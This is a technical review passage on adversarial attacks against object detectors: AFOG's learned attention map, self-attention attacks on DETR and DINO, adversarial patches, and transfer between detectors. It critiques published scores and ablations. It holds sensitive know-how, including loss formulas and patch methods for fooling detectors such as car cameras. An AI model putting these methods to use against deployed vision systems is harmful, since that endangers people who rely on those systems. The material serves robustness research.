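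AFOG's results probably come from COCO's validation split, although Yahn and colleagues name "test-dev" as their test set. They give its size as 5,000 images, which is the size of the validation split. Jayasundara and colleagues, who follow the same set-up and list the same clean scores, name the validation split as their test set. This does not affect the ablation, as long as both versions ran on the same images, but it matters to anyone comparing a new attack with the published scores.

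### What a fair comparison requires

Comparisons between attacks from different papers are much harder to interpret than an ablation. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the experiments differ in several ways. Some use only a subset of a public dataset instead of all of it, and some attack only people instead of all classes. They also use different detectors and scores, and they let an attack query the detector anywhere from once to 100,000 times.

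Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks with public code under the same conditions. Each attack could make at most ten queries and change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels. The main comparison used the 5,000 images of COCO's validation set. They took all detector weights from one software library, because different libraries supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them. Their survey predates AFOG and so does not include it.

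Even with the same perturbation limit, $\epsilon$, attacks may be allowed to change an image by different amounts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) compares how three attacks use $\epsilon$. In EBAD, which combines several detectors to attack another, $\epsilon$ strictly limits how far the finished image can differ from the original. CAA, which changes labels in ways that suit the scene, applies $\epsilon$ only to each optimisation step. OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features, changed some pixel values by 7 levels when $\epsilon$ was 5.

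The choice of score can also favour one attack over another. EBAD tries to give a chosen object a chosen wrong label, so the EBAD paper counts the images in which that succeeds. An attack can succeed on every image yet barely lower mAP if the other objects keep their labels. Winter and colleagues propose two scores to accompany mAP. $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it ignores wrong labels. The classification success ratio is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly.

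If an attack made the detector label every dog as a cat but left the boxes unchanged, $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ would stay about the same while the success ratio for dogs fell to zero. If the attack made the detector miss the dogs entirely, both would fall. A low success ratio could therefore mean either, because mislabeled and missed objects both count as failures. AFOG's ablation reports only mAP, so we can't tell from it whether the learned map mainly helps to hide objects, move their boxes or change their labels.

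Winter and colleagues describe AFOG in their survey but leave it out of their benchmark, which covers OSFD, CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges, an attack that floods a detector with false boxes. Researchers have also developed common tests for defences against adversarial patches, the visible stickers or patterns that some attackers use. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences across 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors.

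For whole-image attacks such as AFOG, these problems suggest five conditions for a fair comparison:

- Both attacks target the same copy of the detector on the same images, and the clean scores match.
- Both attackers have the same access to the detector.
- The finished images stay within the same limit, which the experimenter measures afterwards instead of relying on a setting.
- Both attacks use the same number of gradient computations, and the experimenter tunes the step size of each.
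- Both attacks pursue the same goal, or the scores suit both goals.

AFOG's ablation appears to meet all of these except the tuning of the step size. Its comparisons with other attacks meet fewer.

### Eleven attacks from other papers

Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven other attacks on two detection transformers, using scores from earlier papers. In the table, the limits are converted to brightness levels out of 255, and a dash marks a missing value:

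| Attack | Approach | Limit | Steps | DETR, ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFOG | White-box, whole image | 8 | 10 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GARSDC | Black-box search | 13 | over 3,000 | 6.0 | – |
| GHFD | Transfer from a convolutional detector | 16 | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| GALD | Transfer from image classifiers | 16 | 10 | 20.6 | – |
| AttentionFool | Visible patch | – | 10–150 | 21.0 | – |
| RAP | Transfer, aimed at region proposals | 16 | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
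| OATB | Fixed map based on object locations | 20 | 20 | 26.6 | – |
| RAD | Transfer, aimed at relevance heatmaps | 16 | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| UEA | Transfer, from a trained generator | 16 | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| DAG | Transfer, aimed at proposals' classes | 16 | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| EBAD | Combination of other detectors | 10 | 10 | 34.9 | – |
| DBA | Mainly the background | – | 50 | – | 56.7 |

Yahn and colleagues highlight an 82.7% improvement over GHFD, the next strongest attack on Swin. This is the relative difference between the mAP of 42.3 that remains after GHFD and the 7.3 that remains after AFOG. However, the GHFD attack was transferred from Faster R-CNN, while AFOG had white-box access to Swin. White-box attacks are usually much stronger than transferred ones. DAG, for example, reduced a Faster R-CNN's mAP to nearly zero in a white-box attack, but in this table it left DETR with 28.6.

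AFOG would have come first on both Swin-L and DETR even without the map. The map's largest gain on any detector in the ablation was 30.6%, so without it AFOG would have scored at most 10.5 on Swin-L, still 75% below GHFD's score, and at most 5.9 on DETR, just below GARSDC's 6.0.

AFOG outperforms the other attacks even though their listed limits are all higher, which makes its lead more impressive. The claim that it also uses the fewest steps is only partly right, because GALD, RAD and EBAD also use ten steps, as AFOG does.

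The division between white-box and transfer attacks is not always clear. Yahn and colleagues label OATB as white-box, but its inventors call it a "transfer-based black-box" attack in their title. They label GARSDC as a transfer attack but discuss it among the white-box methods, and its title describes it as black-box. They count EBAD as white-box because it needs the target's loss to adjust its combination of detectors, whereas Nguyen and colleagues classify it as black-box.

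EBAD's score of 34.9 and AFOG's 4.1 may also use different measures. EBAD's score comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who report a clean mAP of 52.8 for YOLOv3 on COCO. That is far above YOLOv3's usual score on COCO's main measure, so they probably used the easier single threshold of 0.5. If they did the same for DETR, EBAD's score would be lower on AFOG's measure. The gap between the two attacks would then shrink, but their order would be unlikely to change.

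Five of the other scores, for GHFD, RAD, UEA, DAG and RAP, come from the paper that introduced GHFD. Yahn and colleagues list no clean scores for any of the eleven attacks, so the "Swin" column doesn't show whether the earlier attacks targeted a model as accurate as the DINO Swin-L that AFOG attacked.

The comparison doesn't include an ordinary white-box attack on the whole image, such as PGD on the detector's own loss. The closest substitute is AFOG with its map switched off. PGD with a different objective can do better than AFOG. Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DETR to 0.97 by attacking its self-attention, using the same limit and number of steps as AFOG but no map.

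The scores are also weak evidence on whether a learned map beats a fixed one. Yahn and colleagues argue that it does, because their map can follow the detector's weaknesses instead of relying on assumptions about foreground or background. OATB and DBA use such assumptions, but they differ from AFOG in much more than their maps. Testing the claim would require running AFOG with a fixed map in place of the learned one.

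### The comparison with TOG

TOG is a much closer match, since both are white-box attacks with ten signed steps and the same per-pixel limit. Yahn and colleagues compare them on three convolutional detectors and the VOC 2007 dataset, again using published scores for TOG:

| Detector | Clean mAP | TOG mAP | AFOG mAP | Structural similarity (TOG / AFOG) | Seconds per image (TOG / AFOG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
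| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 0.875 / 0.801 | 0.98 / 1.31 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.879 / 0.793 | 0.39 / 0.49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.862 / 0.788 | 1.68 / 2.11 |

AFOG is slightly stronger than TOG on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN, lowering mAP by a further 0.36 and 0.26 points. On YOLOv3 it is weaker, leaving four times as much mAP as TOG, a difference of 1.72 points. Both attacks leave mAP so low that all three detectors are practically useless. If the learned map gave a large general advantage over signed gradient steps, AFOG should clearly beat TOG on all three.

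AFOG differs from TOG in its loss as well as its learned map. On YOLOv3, TOG's loss includes objectness, while AFOG's published loss covers only boxes and classes. Attacking objectness may remove YOLOv3's detections more directly. SSD has no separate objectness score, which would fit AFOG's better result there. TOG's vanishing variant did even better on YOLOv3, but Yahn and colleagues don't report a matching result for AFOG's vanishing variant.

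Structural similarity is 0.07 to 0.09 lower under AFOG than under TOG on all three detectors, which indicates more distortion. AFOG's Euclidean distances are three to six times smaller, which would indicate less, but the two sets of distances may not be comparable because the scaling of AFOG's is unknown. AFOG also left about 15% of pixels unchanged on these detectors, compared with about 2% for TOG. The map may have reduced the changes to those pixels, or the software may have treated parts of the image differently. Figures for AFOG without its map would help distinguish these explanations.

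On Faster R-CNN, AFOG's changes are more visible than those of DAG and RAP as measured by structural similarity to the original image, contrary to the claim that AFOG is harder to see than other attacks. DAG reduced mAP to 3.56 with a similarity of 0.999, and RAP reduced it to 4.78 with 0.994. AFOG lowered mAP by one or two points more, but its similarity was only 0.788. Its advantage is speed, at 2.1 seconds per image compared with 8.0 for DAG and 4.0 for RAP.

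AFOG's exact scores are uncertain too. Yahn and colleagues give its mAP as 2.62 on YOLOv3 and 2.07 on Faster R-CNN in the text, but 2.28 and 2.38 in their table. The order of AFOG and TOG is the same either way. AFOG's lead on Faster R-CNN is 0.57 points in the text and 0.26 in the table, so the 0.31-point discrepancy is larger than the lead in the table. The numbers may come from an uncorrected draft or from different runs, in which case the variation between runs is as large as the lead.

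### Experiments that could isolate the map

The ablation shows that AFOG works better with the map than without it, but not why. The map changes several things at once: which pixels move faster, how long the steps are on average, and how the accumulated noise affects the image. A few extra experiments could separate these effects, each with the same loss and limit:

| Experiment | What it would mean if AFOG did no better |
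|---|---|
| The same weights, moved to random pixels | The positions of the weights don't matter |
| A longer noise step and no map | The gain comes from longer steps |
| An adaptive optimiser and no map | Any good rule for step sizes gives the gain |
| More steps, with and without the map | The map only saves time |
| A fixed map based on object boxes | Learning the map adds nothing over a rule |
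| Equal weight for each object in the loss and no map | The gain comes from balancing objects |

Making the random map by moving the weights to random pixels would change their positions and also break the link between each weight and the noise at its pixel, so a poor result could have either cause. A second version could keep the direction of each weight's update but swap the sizes between pixels. If that version matched AFOG, the attack would need only the direction of the map's gradient, not its size.

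An adaptive optimiser, such as the one in Li and colleagues' attack, also gives each pixel its own step size and may strengthen a short attack run without an attention map. A fair comparison would tune the optimiser's step size as carefully as Yahn and colleagues tuned the map's.

Tests with more steps would show whether the map leads to better perturbations or just reaches similar ones sooner. Jayasundara and colleagues came closest to an independent rerun when they plotted AFOG's adversarial mAP on DETR with ResNet-50 for different limits and numbers of steps, but they did not plot AFOG without its map. For their tables of white-box results, they used the scores that Yahn and colleagues had published.

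Testing the map with the vanishing objective would also be useful. That variant already leaves only 2.7 points of mAP on average. If the map improved it by the same 15.1%, the gain would be about half a point, and an attacker who mainly wanted low mAP could do without the map.

The mAP of a whole dataset also doesn't show which objects are still detected after an attack. Yahn and colleagues found that when AFOG failed on an image, it most often failed on the central subject, such as a person. In their examples, ViTDet, EVA and DETA also still detected people after being attacked. Central subjects are often large, and Chen and colleagues had attributed some failures of their balanced attack to large objects. Separate results for small, medium and large objects would show whether AFOG has the same weakness and whether the map reduces it.

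Grouping the images by number of objects would show whether the map helps by resolving conflicts between objects. If the map helped equally in every group, that would suggest the benefit comes from longer or better-chosen steps instead. The comparison would need to use images with objects of similar size, because large objects leave room for fewer neighbours.

These experiments would not need much computing time. On the A100 processor that Yahn and colleagues used, AFOG takes about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR with ResNet-50, or about two hours for 5,000 images. Running all six experiments with five random seeds each would take about 60 hours at ten steps, and runs with more steps would take longer. InternImage would take nearly nine hours per run and EVA about 75, so using a sample of the images would be more practical for the largest detectors.

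## Is the detector's own attention the weak point?

AFOG's ablation shows that the learned map strengthens the attack somewhat, but not what changes inside the detector. To find out, Yahn and colleagues plotted AFOG's adversarial attention map and DETR's self-attention for a few images. They argue that AFOG breaks the relationships between image regions that DETR learned in training. Jayasundara and colleagues went further and built an attack that optimises only the damage to self-attention.

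### What AFOG's maps show

In one example, the attack targets DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone on a photograph of a boat. The map is brightest on the main objects in the first steps, then spreads to their surroundings, including patches of sky above the boat. Yahn and colleagues consider this an advantage of learning the map, because a rule based on object boxes would not have selected the sky.

The spread could have other causes, though. A pixel may be bright because its random starting noise happened to point in the right direction. And if the software stops updating pixels that have reached the perturbation limit, weights on the objects could stop growing early while those around them catch up, so the surroundings would brighten without becoming more important.

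Yahn and colleagues' main example for self-attention is an image of an elephant. They chose a point on its body and plotted how strongly DETR's last encoder layer connects that point to the rest of the image. At first, the strong connections follow the elephant's shape. They weaken as the attack proceeds, and by the eighth step the pattern bears almost no relation to the elephant.

Yahn and colleagues compare one successful attack with two failures in three more examples. In the successful attack, the adversarial attention map was bright on the main objects, and DETR's self-attention lost its structure. In the first failure, the map put much of its weight on a distant person on the left, and DETR then reported many false objects there. In the second, the map missed a fire hydrant, which DETR continued to detect. Self-attention kept its structure in both failures, and they conclude that the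 map had learned to focus on the wrong pixels.

These images show only an association between disrupted self-attention and missed detections. The disruption may cause the missed detections, or damaged features from the backbone may cause both. The low weights on the hydrant may even result from the attack's failure on it. With a cross-entropy loss, an object that the detector still recognises with high confidence contributes very little gradient, so its weights have little reason to rise. Yahn and colleagues also selected the images knowing how each attack had turned out. A measurement over all 5,000 test images would be stronger evidence. Plots from AFOG without its map would also help, because self-attention may lose its structure just as quickly without the map.

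They describe the damage to DETR as "catastrophic forgetting", which is misleading. The term normally refers to a network losing an old skill because training on a new task has overwritten its parameters. AFOG freezes the parameters and changes only the image, so DETR would still detect the elephant in the clean photograph.

### An attack on self-attention alone

To test whether disrupted self-attention causes the failures, an experimenter has to intervene on it. Jayasundara and colleagues first run the detector on the clean image and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.5. They collect every token whose position lies inside one of these boxes in a set $\mathcal{O}$. Each of these tokens has a row of scores $Z_t$ in every head, which are the values of $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$ before the softmax turns them into weights. The attack replaces each clean row with a corrupted target row $Z^\star_t$,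 which stays fixed, and then looks for a perturbation that brings the real scores close to the target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n_h|\mathcal{O}|\,S}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{\star(m)}_{ts}\Big)^2$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of heads and $S$ the number of tokens. The formula contains no box or class loss, so the attack stops using the detections after the first run. By default, it targets only the last encoder layer.

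The average is taken over tokens, not objects, so an object that covers 200 tokens has fifty times the influence of one that covers four. Jayasundara and colleagues don't report results by object size or by the number of objects, so it is unclear whether small objects survive the attack more often.

They tried four target rows. The table shows what each one does to a made-up row with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1 for four tokens, along with the mAP that remained on COCO:

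| Target | Change to the scores | Weights after the softmax | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | – | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| None (random noise) | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | All become zero | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | Their order reverses | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | The lowest becomes the highest, the rest drop to the minimum | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
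| Permutation | They move to random tokens | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

With the same perturbation limit and number of steps, standard AFOG left DETR at 4.1 and DINO at 7.3. On DETR, the new attack was stronger than AFOG even with a quarter of the limit or half the steps.

Jayasundara and colleagues state in their abstract that detection falls below 3 mAP for all four targets, but this is true only of DETR. On DINO, the dispersion target left 4.73 mAP, and the permutation target was weaker than AFOG. The headline score of 1.44 mAP is the best of four attempts and is compared with a single version of AFOG.

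Dispersion may be weaker on DINO because its deformable attention has each object token sample only a few locations of its own. Even with equal weights, many of those locations may lie on the right object, whereas equal weights in DETR make every object token average over the whole image.

### Why the attack uses scores before the softmax

The softmax weakens the gradients that pass through it. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured this effect in several transformers, including DETR. A small change in a head's input changes its output $O=AV$ in two ways:

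$$dO=(dA)\,V+A\,(dV)$$

The first term is the change in the attention weights, and the second is the change in the values they combine. On one test image, the first term was typically between 3% and 19% as large as the second, depending on the encoder layer. An attack that follows the gradient of a detection loss therefore treats the attention weights as nearly constant and works mainly through the values. This suggests the loss of structure in the elephant example was largely a side effect of AFOG's changes to the features.

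Jayasundara and colleagues tested the softmax's role by setting targets for the attention weights instead of the attention scores. DETR's mAP after the attack rose from 0.97 to 7.96 with dispersion and from 1.28 to 7.45 with re-ranking, so both weight-based versions were weaker than AFOG.

The softmax shrinks some gradients more than others, which could change the signs that PGD uses. Shrinking them all equally would not, so small gradients alone can't explain this difference. The slope of a weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but about 0.001 for a weight of 1/850. A loss on the weights therefore responds mostly to the few tokens that already have large weights, while a loss on the scores responds to all 850.

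### What the controls leave open

Random noise with the same limit lowered mAP by only 2.2 points on DETR and 0.6 on DINO, so the size of the perturbation doesn't explain the damage. But the noise wasn't optimised, so this control doesn't establish that self-attention is a better target than other quantities inside the detector. A closer control would use the same procedure to corrupt the backbone's features or the encoder's output. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a loss on internal features worked better than two attacks on the final output of Faster R-CNN, a detector without self-attention.

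Jayasundara and colleagues also applied dispersion to one encoder layer of DETR at a time. The remaining mAP was 3.60, 4.61, 7.36, 3.36, 2.57 and 0.97 for the first through sixth layers. Attacking all six together left 1.03. They attribute the strength of the attack on the last layer to that layer's position directly before the decoder. Attacks on the second and third layers were weaker than AFOG, so disrupting self-attention does not always do more damage than attacking the output.

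Attacking the last layer may also work better because it damages earlier features. To change the last layer's attention scores, the perturbation has to act through the backbone and the five encoder layers before it, and it may damage the features at each stage. Queries, keys and values are all computed from these features, so setting the scores of a dog's tokens to zero may require a perturbation that also erases what identifies them as a dog. Each encoder layer adds its attention output to a token's existing features, so a token could keep much of its information even if the last layer's self-attention were useless. Since the attack left less than 1 mAP, it probably damaged those features too.

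Swapping attention matrices between two runs could separate these effects. The detector would process the clean image with the attention weights from the attacked image, then the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean one. If self-attention is the main cause, detection should fail in the first run and largely recover in the second. Jayasundara and colleagues leave to future work the question of how corrupted attention leads to failed detections.

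### Comparison with the vanishing attack

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with eleven earlier ones, including standard AFOG, but not with AFOG's vanishing variant, which was already much stronger than the standard version on most detectors. Both teams report scores for eight of the same models, and the attention attack uses dispersion on all of them:

| Detector | Standard AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Attention attack, dispersion |
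|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The attention attack is clearly the strongest on both DETR models. The vanishing attack is stronger on all six DINO models, leaving a mean of 2.5, compared with 5.7 for dispersion and 7.2 for standard AFOG. The largest gap is on EVA, where the vanishing attack left 4.1 and dispersion left 11.56, which is barely better than standard AFOG.

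Re-ranking might change this order. On Swin-L it left 1.44, below the vanishing attack's 2.4, but Jayasundara and colleagues don't report it for the other DINO models. For a fair comparison, they would also need to choose the target in advance or give the vanishing attack the same chance to try several versions.

For detectors with deformable attention, these scores don't support the claim that corrupting self-attention is more disruptive than attacking the output. The vanishing attack targets the output, and its loss has no self-attention term. The claim is better supported for the original DETR, where every token can attend to every other.

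### What the Lipschitz result proves

Jayasundara and colleagues justify targeting self-attention partly by citing a theorem about its sensitivity. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most $K$ times as much. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

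A case with one number per token shows why. Suppose token $i$ has the value zero. Its scores are then all zero, so it gives equal weight to all $N$ tokens, and its output is their mean. If its value changes slightly, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac{1}{N}$$

where $a$ is the product of the query and key parameters. The more widely the other tokens are spread, the faster the weights shift towards one side. With $a=1$ and tokens at 0, 1 and −1, the rate is 1. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10, it is 67, so raising the first token by 0.01 raises its output by 0.67. Since the spread has no upper limit, neither does the rate.

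Kim and colleagues point out that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and the inputs in a real detector are bounded. Pixel brightness has a limit, so the features computed from an image are bounded too, though the bound may be large. Normalisation layers between transformer blocks also keep the inputs to self-attention within a fixed range. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, under such a bound, the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. They constructed inputs that reached this growth rate in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, but on ordinary text the growth was closer to the fourth root. For 850 tokens, the square root is about 29 and the fourth root is about 5.4, and each must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the model.

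The theorem therefore describes a worst case for one component. It doesn't show that a change of 8/255 in the pixels can produce the features that make self-attention so sensitive, or that self-attention is more fragile than the backbone. It also covers only dot-product attention, not DINO's deformable attention. Having a Lipschitz constant doesn't protect a detector either. Convolutional networks have one, yet both TOG and AFOG cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83 to less than 3. Jayasundara and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns the features and a worst-case rate, and they rely on their experiments for the rest.

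### How a patch can capture every query

Patch attacks give better evidence that damage can spread through self-attention. The attacker replaces a small part of the image with a visible pattern and may choose its colours freely. Lovisotto and colleagues introduced Attention-Fool, an early attack of this kind, which makes all the tokens in DETR draw on the one that the patch covers. For a target token $i^*$, the loss in one head is the average score that the $n$ queries give to its key:

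$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The attack raises one key's average score across the queries. It works because the queries in a trained transformer often lie close together, at some distance from the keys. Moving one key towards the queries then raises its score with nearly all of them. If the queries and keys were mixed together, moving the key closer to some queries would move it away from others. In a controlled simulation, the attack needed a smaller change when the projection weights were larger, the vectors were longer or the inputs' mean was further from zero.

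Because the softmax is exponential, the patch needs only a moderately higher attention score than the other tokens to dominate. With 850 tokens and equal scores, each token receives 0.12% of the weight. If one token's score rises 8.9 above the rest, it receives 90%. The other tokens then take in mostly the patch's content, wherever they are in the image, so a single patch can affect many objects without a separate perturbation for each.

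On DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues placed the patch near the top-left corner and targeted only the first encoder layer. They ran 1,000 optimisation steps on each of 100 COCO images and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, gave these mAP scores:

| What the patch was optimised for | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.0 | 54.4 |
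| Labelling objects as background | 34.9 | 31.8 |
| Self-attention only | 29.5 | 2.1 |
| Both | 21.0 | 2.1 |

Misdirecting self-attention did more damage than attacking the labels directly, although the advantage depended on the detector. With a 48-by-48-pixel patch, both attacks left ResNet-50 at about 42 mAP.

Lovisotto and colleagues also came close to showing cause by restoring the target token to its clean value while leaving the rest of the patched image's features unchanged. For the patch optimised for both goals, mAP rose from 21.0 to 51.9 on ResNet-50 and from 2.1 to 48.9 on ResNet-101. For the patch optimised only for labels, it rose by just 4.1 and 1.6 points. Nearly all of Attention-Fool's damage therefore came from one token in the corner, and in a transformer a token can influence the others only through attention. The token supplies a value as well as a key, so the test does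 not separate the effect of changed attention weights from that of changed content. The test also used a visible patch with unlimited colours, so it can't show how a faint perturbation over the whole image works.

### Patches against deformable attention

Attention-Fool relies on a key that all queries share. Deformable attention has no such key, because each query attends to its own few predicted locations. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack of this older type had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with larger patches.

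They attack the predicted locations instead. If $p_q$ is the reference point for query $q$, $\Delta p_{qk}$ the offset to its $k$-th reading location and $T_k$ a point chosen by the attacker, the attack reduces the average of

$$\big\|p_q+\Delta p_{qk}-T_k\big\|^2$$

over all queries, heads and layers. A second loss raises the weights at these locations. In the strongest version, two patches share the work. The source patch redirects the reading locations to the target patch, whose pattern raises the detector's own loss. A standalone version combines both tasks in one patch.

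Both versions reduced average precision to zero on Deformable DETR with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. Redirecting the locations without attacking the detector's loss also worked, but required larger patches. More source or target patches strengthened the attack, and adding attention layers to the detector weakened it. The evidence is limited because Alam and colleagues trained the patches on 360 frames and tested them on only 40.

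On DINO, Jayasundara and colleagues' attack sets targets only for the attention weights and not for the reading locations, although the locations may still move as the features change. A whole-image attack that also targeted the locations might therefore be stronger on DINO than dispersion.

### Restricting the attack to the object

An attack may also not need to influence every token. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the patch on the object and increases self-attention only between the patch and the other tokens in the same detected box. Tokens on one object tend to have similar features, so a single pattern can influence them more easily than both the object and a varied background. Newer detectors also concentrate their queries around objects, which makes a local attack more likely to work on several designs.

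The second part of the attack targets the decoder. Each object query receives information from the encoder's output through cross-attention, and the detector adds this to the query's existing content. In DETR's later decoder layers, the existing content increasingly dominates, which reduces the patch's influence. Wang and colleagues therefore include a loss that lowers the existing content's share. A third loss pushes the detector to classify the object as background.

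Wang and colleagues optimised the patch on DETR and tested it on five other detection transformers, using only images of people. On the INRIA Person dataset, it lowered average precision at an IoU of 0.5 by an average of 57.7 points, compared with 39.3 for the next best attack. DINO was the most resistant, losing 38.5 of its 85.0 points. On people in COCO, they report an average drop of 33.8 points, but the drops calculated from their scores for the five detectors average 39.2, which would make the lead over the next best attack about 10 points rather than the 5 they report.

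The ablation suggests that the local self-attention loss matters most. A patch without either attention loss lowered average precision by 30.1 points on INRIA. Adding only the decoder loss increased that drop by 4.3 points, while adding only the self-attention loss increased it by more than 20. With the full attack, the patch gained 4.8 times as much attention from tokens on the object as from the background, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool, an earlier attack that seeks attention from the whole image.

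## Tests on unseen, physical and defended detectors

Most of the scores so far come from white-box attacks on stored images, where the attacker edits the file after the camera has recorded it. Someone who uploads pictures to a website can also edit the file, but may know nothing about the detector. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can't edit the file and has little time. AFOG needs about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, and a camera running at 25 frames per second records 37 more images in that time. The operator may also have trained the detector to resist attacks or put a filter in front of it.

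### From one detection transformer to another

Jayasundara and colleagues computed perturbations on DETR and tested them on DINO, then did the reverse. Both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone, with clean scores of 42.1 mAP for DETR and 49.2 for DINO. The last column adds the transfer rate, which Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) define in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* as the points lost by the target detector divided by the points lost by the source:

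| Direction | Attack | mAP on source | mAP on target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | AFOG | 4.1 | 17.81 | 83% |
| DETR to DINO | Self-attention | 0.97 | 12.19 | 90% |
| DINO to DETR | AFOG | 5.3 | 13.20 | 66% |
| DINO to DETR | Self-attention | 4.18 | 12.35 | 66% |

Both attacks still seriously damage a detector whose gradients they never used. The self-attention attack leads by 5.6 points when transferred from DETR to DINO, but by less than one point from DINO to DETR. The smaller lead could be chance, since Jayasundara and colleagues report no repeated runs.

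White-box AFOG left DETR with 4.1 mAP, compared with 12.7 for GHFD transferred from a convolutional detector. A fairer comparison is with AFOG transferred from DINO, which left 13.20, slightly more than GHFD. AFOG used half the perturbation limit and a fifth of the steps, but its source detector was much more like the target. Most of AFOG's lead over GHFD on DETR therefore depends on access to the target. Jayasundara and colleagues didn't transfer AFOG without its map, so the map's effect on transfer is unknown. It could improve transfer by focusing the perturbation on regions that matter to many detectors, or weaken it by fitting the perturbation more closely to the source detector.

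The shared backbone may explain part of the transfer. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked six detectors with one another's perturbations. The detectors combined three designs with two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Perturbations transferred better between designs than between backbones, but the difference was small for the detection transformer, DN-DETR. With a ResNet-50, DN-DETR scored 49.1 on clean images at an IoU of 0.5. Perturbations from convolutional detectors with the same backbone lowered this to about 34, and those from detectors with a ConvNeXt lowered it to between 35.3 and 35.9. Li, Chen and Hu had trained all six detectors to resist attacks, which may have narrowed the difference. Transferring AFOG from DETR with a ResNet-50 to DINO with a Swin-L backbone would be a harder test than the pair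 above.

### Between transformers and convolutional detectors

Nazeri and colleagues studied transfer on a larger scale, with attacks that use no attention map. They attacked four versions of DETR on COCO and on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. On COCO, PGD's transfer rate between versions ranged from 94% to 109%. A rate above 100% is possible because a more accurate target can lose more points.

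PGD attacks on COCO transferred from DETR to the convolutional detector Faster R-CNN at a rate of only 51% to 55%, compared with 67% to 71% for FGSM. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that FGSM's single step may rely less on features specific to DETR. The rates are misleading, however, because FGSM did much less damage to DETR in the first place. An attacker would still choose PGD, since perturbations made on the smallest DETR lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 18 points with PGD (a 55% transfer rate) and about 8 with FGSM (67%).

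Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack for DETR that uses losses from its intermediate decoder layers. The attack transferred at 99.5% to the DETR version with the same backbone and a finer feature grid, but at only 43.5% to Faster R-CNN. This fits the idea that an attack tied to one design weakens on others. The self-attention attack is tied even more closely to its target's design, and Jayasundara and colleagues tested it only on detection transformers.

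On KITTI, the transfer rates to Faster R-CNN were higher, from 72% to 106%, partly because the rate compares points lost and Faster R-CNN started with a higher score. It scored 55.3 on clean KITTI images, while the smallest DETR scored 37.8. PGD's transfer rate of 78% between them corresponds to a loss of 26 points for Faster R-CNN, less than half of its score. DETR lost 88% of its score to the same attack.

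All of these perturbations were generated on DETR and tested on a convolutional detector. Jayasundara and colleagues cite the study as evidence that attacks transfer poorly in the opposite direction, which it did not test. Better evidence comes from a 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, which found that recent attacks transfer poorly to detection transformers such as DINO. DETR also retained 27.2 mAP under the relevance attack, which was designed to transfer.

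### Guidance without gradients

An attacker without a similar detector to practise on may still be able to query the target by submitting images and reading the results. Without a backward pass, estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take 921,600 queries for each step of the attack on a 640 by 480 colour image. An attention map that rules out most of the image could therefore save many queries, even if it would add little to an attack that has gradients.

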